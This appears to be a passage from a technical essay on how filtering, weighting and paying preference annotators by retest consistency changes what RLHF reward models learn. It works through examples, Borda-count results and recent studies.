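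This correction requires two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the anchors as for everything else. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the anchors as representing the same levels of the same quality. Sam violates the second assumption because he rates by comfort. He would give the three anchors about the same score, and their order would depend on chance. Adjusting his scale can't recover information about accuracy, because his ratings weren't based on it.

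An annotator who was only generous or strict would still put the anchors in order, so Sam's failure to do so suggests that he interprets the criterion differently. The anchors can't correct his ratings, but they could detect this difference as long as the company keeps comfort constant across them. If the most accurate reply were also the kindest, he would rank all three correctly. Vignettes matter less for choices between two responses, because a generous annotator favors both equally.

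### Somebody has to define the construct

Each of these methods can show that Sam rewards comfort, but the company can call that a misreading only if someone has defined "helpful". Without a definition, the lens model has no criterion $Y_e$, the designed pairs have no right answers, and there is no rubric to write and nothing to compare an interview with. Harvey and colleagues put the definition before any question or label, but in a project that began with the question "Which response is more helpful?", nobody may have written one.

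The company can find out by having its designers label the same pairs. Suppose five designers each label 13 pairs. If all five mostly choose the informative response, they share a standard, even if they never wrote it down, and Sam's labels depart from it. If three favor the informative responses and two the warm ones, Sam agrees with part of the design team, and the team would have to settle its disagreement before anyone could say whether his labels were wrong.

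## What happens when annotators are selected, weighted or paid by consistency

Designed pairs and interviews take effort to prepare, whereas a retest gives the company a score for every annotator almost for free. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to use such scores in training. A company can exclude annotators who score below a threshold, exclude items on which most annotators are inconsistent, or give each label a weight:

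$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(r_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the reward model $r_\theta$ predicts label $y_i$ for item $x_i$, and a smaller weight $w_i$ makes a bad prediction count less. A company can also pay annotators by their consistency. All these methods use consistency as a stand-in for quality, so they can change which interpretation of the criterion dominates the data.

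### What a filter removes

Filtering annotators by consistency is attractive because careless labels are common and a retest finds them cheaply. Liu and colleagues cite studies that report noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. A company that repeats 20 items and requires at least 14 matching answers removes about 94% of the people who answer at random. For an annotator who labels 400 items, the repeats add 5% to the cost.

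Suppose a share $g$ of all labels are coin tosses, and careful annotators prefer response B with probability $p$. B then wins in the data with probability $(1-g)p + g/2$, so the margin in its favor is multiplied by $1-g$. The number of labels needed to detect that margin grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-g)^2$. If 20% of labels are guesses, the company needs about 56% more labels to learn the same preference, so spending 5% to find the guessers is worthwhile.

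A retest can reveal inconsistency that remains after attention checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete answers and other abnormal behavior, yet its returning participants still changed about a third of their choices. Some of those changes probably came from close calls rather than carelessness, so filtering annotators by them would also remove careful people.

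### Stricter raters in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of filtering on *PluriHarms*. No annotator rated any of its 150 prompts twice, so they filtered by the inconsistency ratio instead of by retest. This ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a harm theme by the variance expected if the ratings were grouped at random. They counted only theme labels on which three language models agreed, and only themes with at least five prompts. They read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

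They then split the annotators at the median. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively, and that treating all annotators alike gives unstable judgments as much weight as stable ones.

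However, the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose two annotators rate 100 prompts: 25 mildly worrying ones about weapons, 25 plainly dangerous ones about weapons, and 50 harmless ones that belong to no theme. The strict annotator gives 100 to every weapons prompt and 0 to the rest. The lenient one gives 100 only to the plainly dangerous prompts and 0 to the rest. Both would repeat every rating on a retest. But the strict annotator's ratings don't vary within the weapons theme, so the ratio is 0. The lenient annotator's ratings have a variance of 2,500 within the theme and 1,875 overall, so the ratio is 1.33. The strict annotator looks much more consistent only because the lenient one distinguishes between prompts on the same theme.

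*PluriHarms* includes such distinctions by design. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to unambiguously harmful, and the final 150 were chosen to cover the whole range. The ratio also varied more between themes than between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), as we would expect if the ratio partly reflected how varied the prompts in each theme were. It is unclear how much of the −0.65 this explains.

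Even if the ratio did measure consistency, the correlation wouldn't show that consistent raters were more accurate. *PluriHarms* gave its raters one example for each end of the scale and told them to judge everything in between by their own values. The task had no set answers, so a lenient rating isn't an error. A filter that favors strict raters would produce the same correlation as one that favors good raters, and only outside evidence, such as expert ratings, could tell the two filters apart.

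Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so filtering by it probably wouldn't exclude any particular group. Filtering would still raise the average harm rating. A real retest could have a similar bias, because someone who gives 100 to anything worrying can't rate it any higher the second time, and people tend to remember extreme answers.

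### How large the effect was

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures look too high.

The two halves of the annotators differ by 13.2 points. Before filtering, the average lies midway between them, so removing one half shifts the average by about 6.6 points.

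The 18.6% doesn't match the details in the appendix. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with sampling from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they sampled only from the low-ratio half, and on 11 when they sampled only from the high-ratio half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but a company would apply only one of these filters. The paper also describes the result as the effect of removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the simulation removed half of all annotators.

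Some of the 17 changes would have happened whichever half of the annotators was removed. *PluriHarms* includes many borderline prompts, with 64% at the middle three of the 11 harm levels. If 52 of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, more than a quarter of random halves will have a majority who consider it harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when they remove annotators at random, so the share due to the ratio is unknown.

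### How a filter changes the majority

A filter based on a real retest can also change what the labels measure. Suppose the health company has 1,000 annotators, of whom 450 read "helpful" as informative, like Ines, and 550 read it as supportive, like Sam. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second pass the retest, 405 and 330 annotators remain. The share who read "helpful" as informative has risen from 45% to 55%.

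The company collects five labels on each pair, and each annotator follows their own interpretation. On pairs where one response informs and the other comforts, filtering out inconsistent annotators raises the chance that the informative response wins the vote from 41% to 59%, though no annotator has changed an answer. This happens to help the health company, whose designers want accuracy. The same filter would hurt a company that wanted a comforting companion for lonely people. Both companies would see only that about a quarter of their annotators had failed the consistency check.

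Pass rates can differ because some criteria are easier to apply than others. Ines judges which explanation is more accurate, and on difficult pairs she might choose the response she usually favors 85% of the time. Her two answers will then match 74.5% of the time. Leo picks the longer response and might misjudge length once in 100 pairs, so his answers will match 98% of the time. If annotators must match on at least 14 of 20 repeats, Ines has a 77% chance of passing. Raising the pass mark to 16 lowers her chance to 39%, while Leo will almost certainly pass at either mark. A stricter filter therefore removes more of the people who attempt the harder judgment.

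How often this happens with real annotators is unknown. The similarity study found that people were about equally consistent on form, which is easy to see, and on meaning, but it had too few repeats to rule out a difference.

Weighting has the same effect as filtering but is more gradual. If the informative readers repeated 90% of their answers and the supportive readers 60%, and the company weighted each reader by that rate, the informative reading would again have 55% of the total weight.

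*RobotEQ 3.0* weights participants by their consistency. In the repeated scenarios, each participant decides twice whether to select each action a robot could take. The share of decisions that stay the same becomes the participant's weight when the researchers average a model's results across people. The researchers don't change anyone's labels, and they treat differences between people as real preferences.

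But the weight also depends on how many actions a person tends to select. Someone who picks one of eight actions at random each time will leave 78% of the decisions unchanged on average, because most actions go unselected both times. Someone who picks four of eight at random will leave 50% unchanged on average. Neither has any preference, but the first gets over one and a half times the weight of the second. A score that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would be about zero for both.

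### What a reward model learns from several readings

After filtering, the company trains one reward model on the remaining annotators' labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model. One of their examples is differences in how annotators interpret the instructions.

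They proved that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. With $n$ responses, the Borda count of response $a$ is its average chance of being preferred to each of the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Suppose there is a third response to the nervous speaker, C, which says only, "Your body is releasing adrenaline." Ines's group ranks the full explanation (A) first, C second and the sympathetic reply (B) last. Sam's group ranks B first, A second because it at least says that the symptoms will pass, and C last.

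| Response | Borda count before the filter (45% informative) | Borda count after the filter (55% informative) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the full explanation | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| B, the sympathetic reply | 55% | 45% |
| C, the short explanation | 22.5% | 27.5% |

Before the filter, 55% of annotators prefer B to A, but the reward model ranks A first because everyone prefers A to C, whereas only Sam's group prefers B to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores imply that 63% of annotators prefer A to B, when only 45% do. After the filter, the majority prefers A to B, but the ranking is the same.

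The result also depends on the third response. If it were a weaker version of B, such as "You'll be fine", both groups would prefer B to it, and B would come first before and after the filter. Because a response's score depends on the responses it was compared with as well as on who judged it, a company can't predict the reward model's ranking just by counting how many annotators hold each reading.

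The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. In practice, most pairs appear only once in a dataset and reward models generalize across prompts, so the Borda count is an idealized description of their scores.

With enough data, careless guessing doesn't affect the ranking. If a share $g$ of the labels on every pair are coin tosses, each Borda count becomes $(1-g)\,\mathrm{BC}(a) + g/2$, which brings the counts closer together but leaves their order unchanged. People with a different interpretation do affect the ranking, however much data the company collects. A retest is good at removing guesses, a problem that more labels would also solve, but it doesn't remove the effect of different interpretations.

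A retest won't catch annotators who misreport their preferences strategically, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can give people a reason to do so. If Sam's group claimed to prefer C to A, A's count before the filter would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and their favorite, B, would come first. They would pass the retest by giving the same false answer both times. Hired annotators may have little reason to misreport, but users who rate a chatbot's replies might.

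Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a mixture of criteria, using Anthropic's early preference data, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then checked how often each model gave the higher score to a harmful response when a user had tried to trick the chatbot into producing one. The rate was 52.4% for the helpfulness model, 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. Each criterion was clear to the people applying it, but the combined model was trained without information about which criterion lay behind each label.

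Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one score. The response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A low figure could mean that a company's annotators are using different criteria, or that individual annotators are randomly inconsistent, since the paper counts both as hidden context. The company would need a retest to tell which.

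### Paying for matches

Liu and colleagues take the retest a step further and use it to set pay. In their model, the annotator chooses the level of commitment, $\eta$, and more commitment takes more effort. The company benefits from commitment but can't see it, so it pays according to matches on $n$ repeated items. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts with an ideal one, in which the company could observe commitment directly:

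- **Bonus contract.** The annotator gets a base salary, plus a bonus if the number of matches reaches a threshold.
- **Linear contract.** The annotator's pay rises steadily with the share of matches.

Both contracts leave the company worse off than the ideal would, because a retest score depends partly on luck and the annotators in the model dislike uncertain pay. With $n$ repeats, the loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus contract and $1/n$ for the linear one. Increasing the repeats from 20 to 80 would cut the loss to about 41% of its original size with the bonus contract and 25% with the linear one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

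The loss also depends on how much each repeated item reveals about commitment. They measure this by the Fisher information,

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}.$$

For a retest, $c$ is $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is how often a committed annotator ends up guessing anyway. For an expert audit, $c$ is $\bar{c}$, the average of how strongly the annotator and the expert lean the same way. If $\eta$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\bar{c}$ is 0.16, the information per item is 2.36 for the retest and 0.026 for the audit. Under a linear contract, the company would need about 90 times as many audited items as retested items to do equally well.

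That advantage depends on committed people rarely changing their answers. Liu and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.02 in their main pay simulations. If the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were all fully committed, $\delta$ was about 0.64. The information per item would then be 0.14, and the company would need 16 times as many repeats as with a $\delta$ of 0.1.

In the model, a low $\bar{c}$ is only a weakness of the audit, but it can also be a sign that the annotator judges by a different criterion. A contract based on the retest pays Sam and Ines equally.

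The contract rewards matches. In Liu and colleagues' model, annotators can choose how hard to try but not what to judge by, so they can only get more matches by considering more pairs properly. Real annotators have easier ways to match, such as following a simple rule or keeping notes. So while a filter only changes who stays, a contract can also change how those people judge. Suppose the company pays $20 per shift multiplied by the match rate. On the difficult pairs, Leo earns $19.60 and Ines $14.90. Ines would earn more, with less work, if she stopped thinking about accuracy and chose the longer response.

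A company can instead base annotators' pay on questions whose answers it already knows, as in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a follow-up to Liu and colleagues' work. This ties pay to a standard outside the annotator's own labels, but it would expose Sam or Leo only if the questions included pairs on which their criteria gave the wrong answer. If the correct response was always both kinder and longer, both men would earn full pay.

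### Experiments on reliability and training

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested this with retest scores. The closest evidence is in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which weighted annotators by how well they agreed with an estimated consensus.

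Their method assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. It starts with a guess at the true preferences, estimates each annotator's accuracy against that guess, and uses those accuracies to improve the guess, repeating until the estimates settle. It then drops the pairs it labels as ties and gives the others more weight when reliable annotators agree about them.

Huang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two language models and three training methods, all of which train the chatbot directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured how often the resulting chatbots beat older GPT-4 models on two automated benchmarks, which gave three scores per chatbot. Their approach improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. With the most common training method and a Llama model trained on MultiPref,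 the win rate on the harder benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

Most of that gain came from the new labels. When Huang and colleagues added only the weights to the ordinary combined labels, the win rate was 42.5%, slightly worse than with no changes. With the new labels and no weights, it was 45.4%. Under the new labels, 29% of MultiPref's pairs were ties, up from 12%, so the method discarded many more pairs. Some of the improvement may have come from leaving out contested pairs, regardless of who labeled them. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence raised the win rate to 45.2%, though it slightly lowered one of the other two scores.

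On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few pairs, so a company that filtered by score would drop people for lack of data. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record in place of an annotator's identity. That makes it hard to attribute the gains on that dataset to finding reliable people.

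Reliability in this sense and a retest can also favor opposite groups of annotators. Among the health company's 1,000 annotators, 55% read "helpful" as supportive. On pairs where the readings conflict, a method that looks for a consensus would probably take the comforting response as the true preference and rate Ines as less reliable, even if she repeated every answer. The retest filter, by contrast, increased her group's share of the labels. Huang and colleagues' results are evidence that cleaning up disagreement can produce chatbots that do better on benchmarks, but they don't show whether a retest filter would do the same.

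A company could test this by training one reward model on the annotators who pass a retest and another on an equally large random sample of all its annotators, to control for the amount of data. It should score both models on pairs where different interpretations of the criterion favor different responses and an expert has chosen the response that fits the designers' definition. On ordinary pairs, the model trained on consistent annotators might do better just because its labels were less noisy, even if selecting those annotators had moved it toward the wrong criterion.
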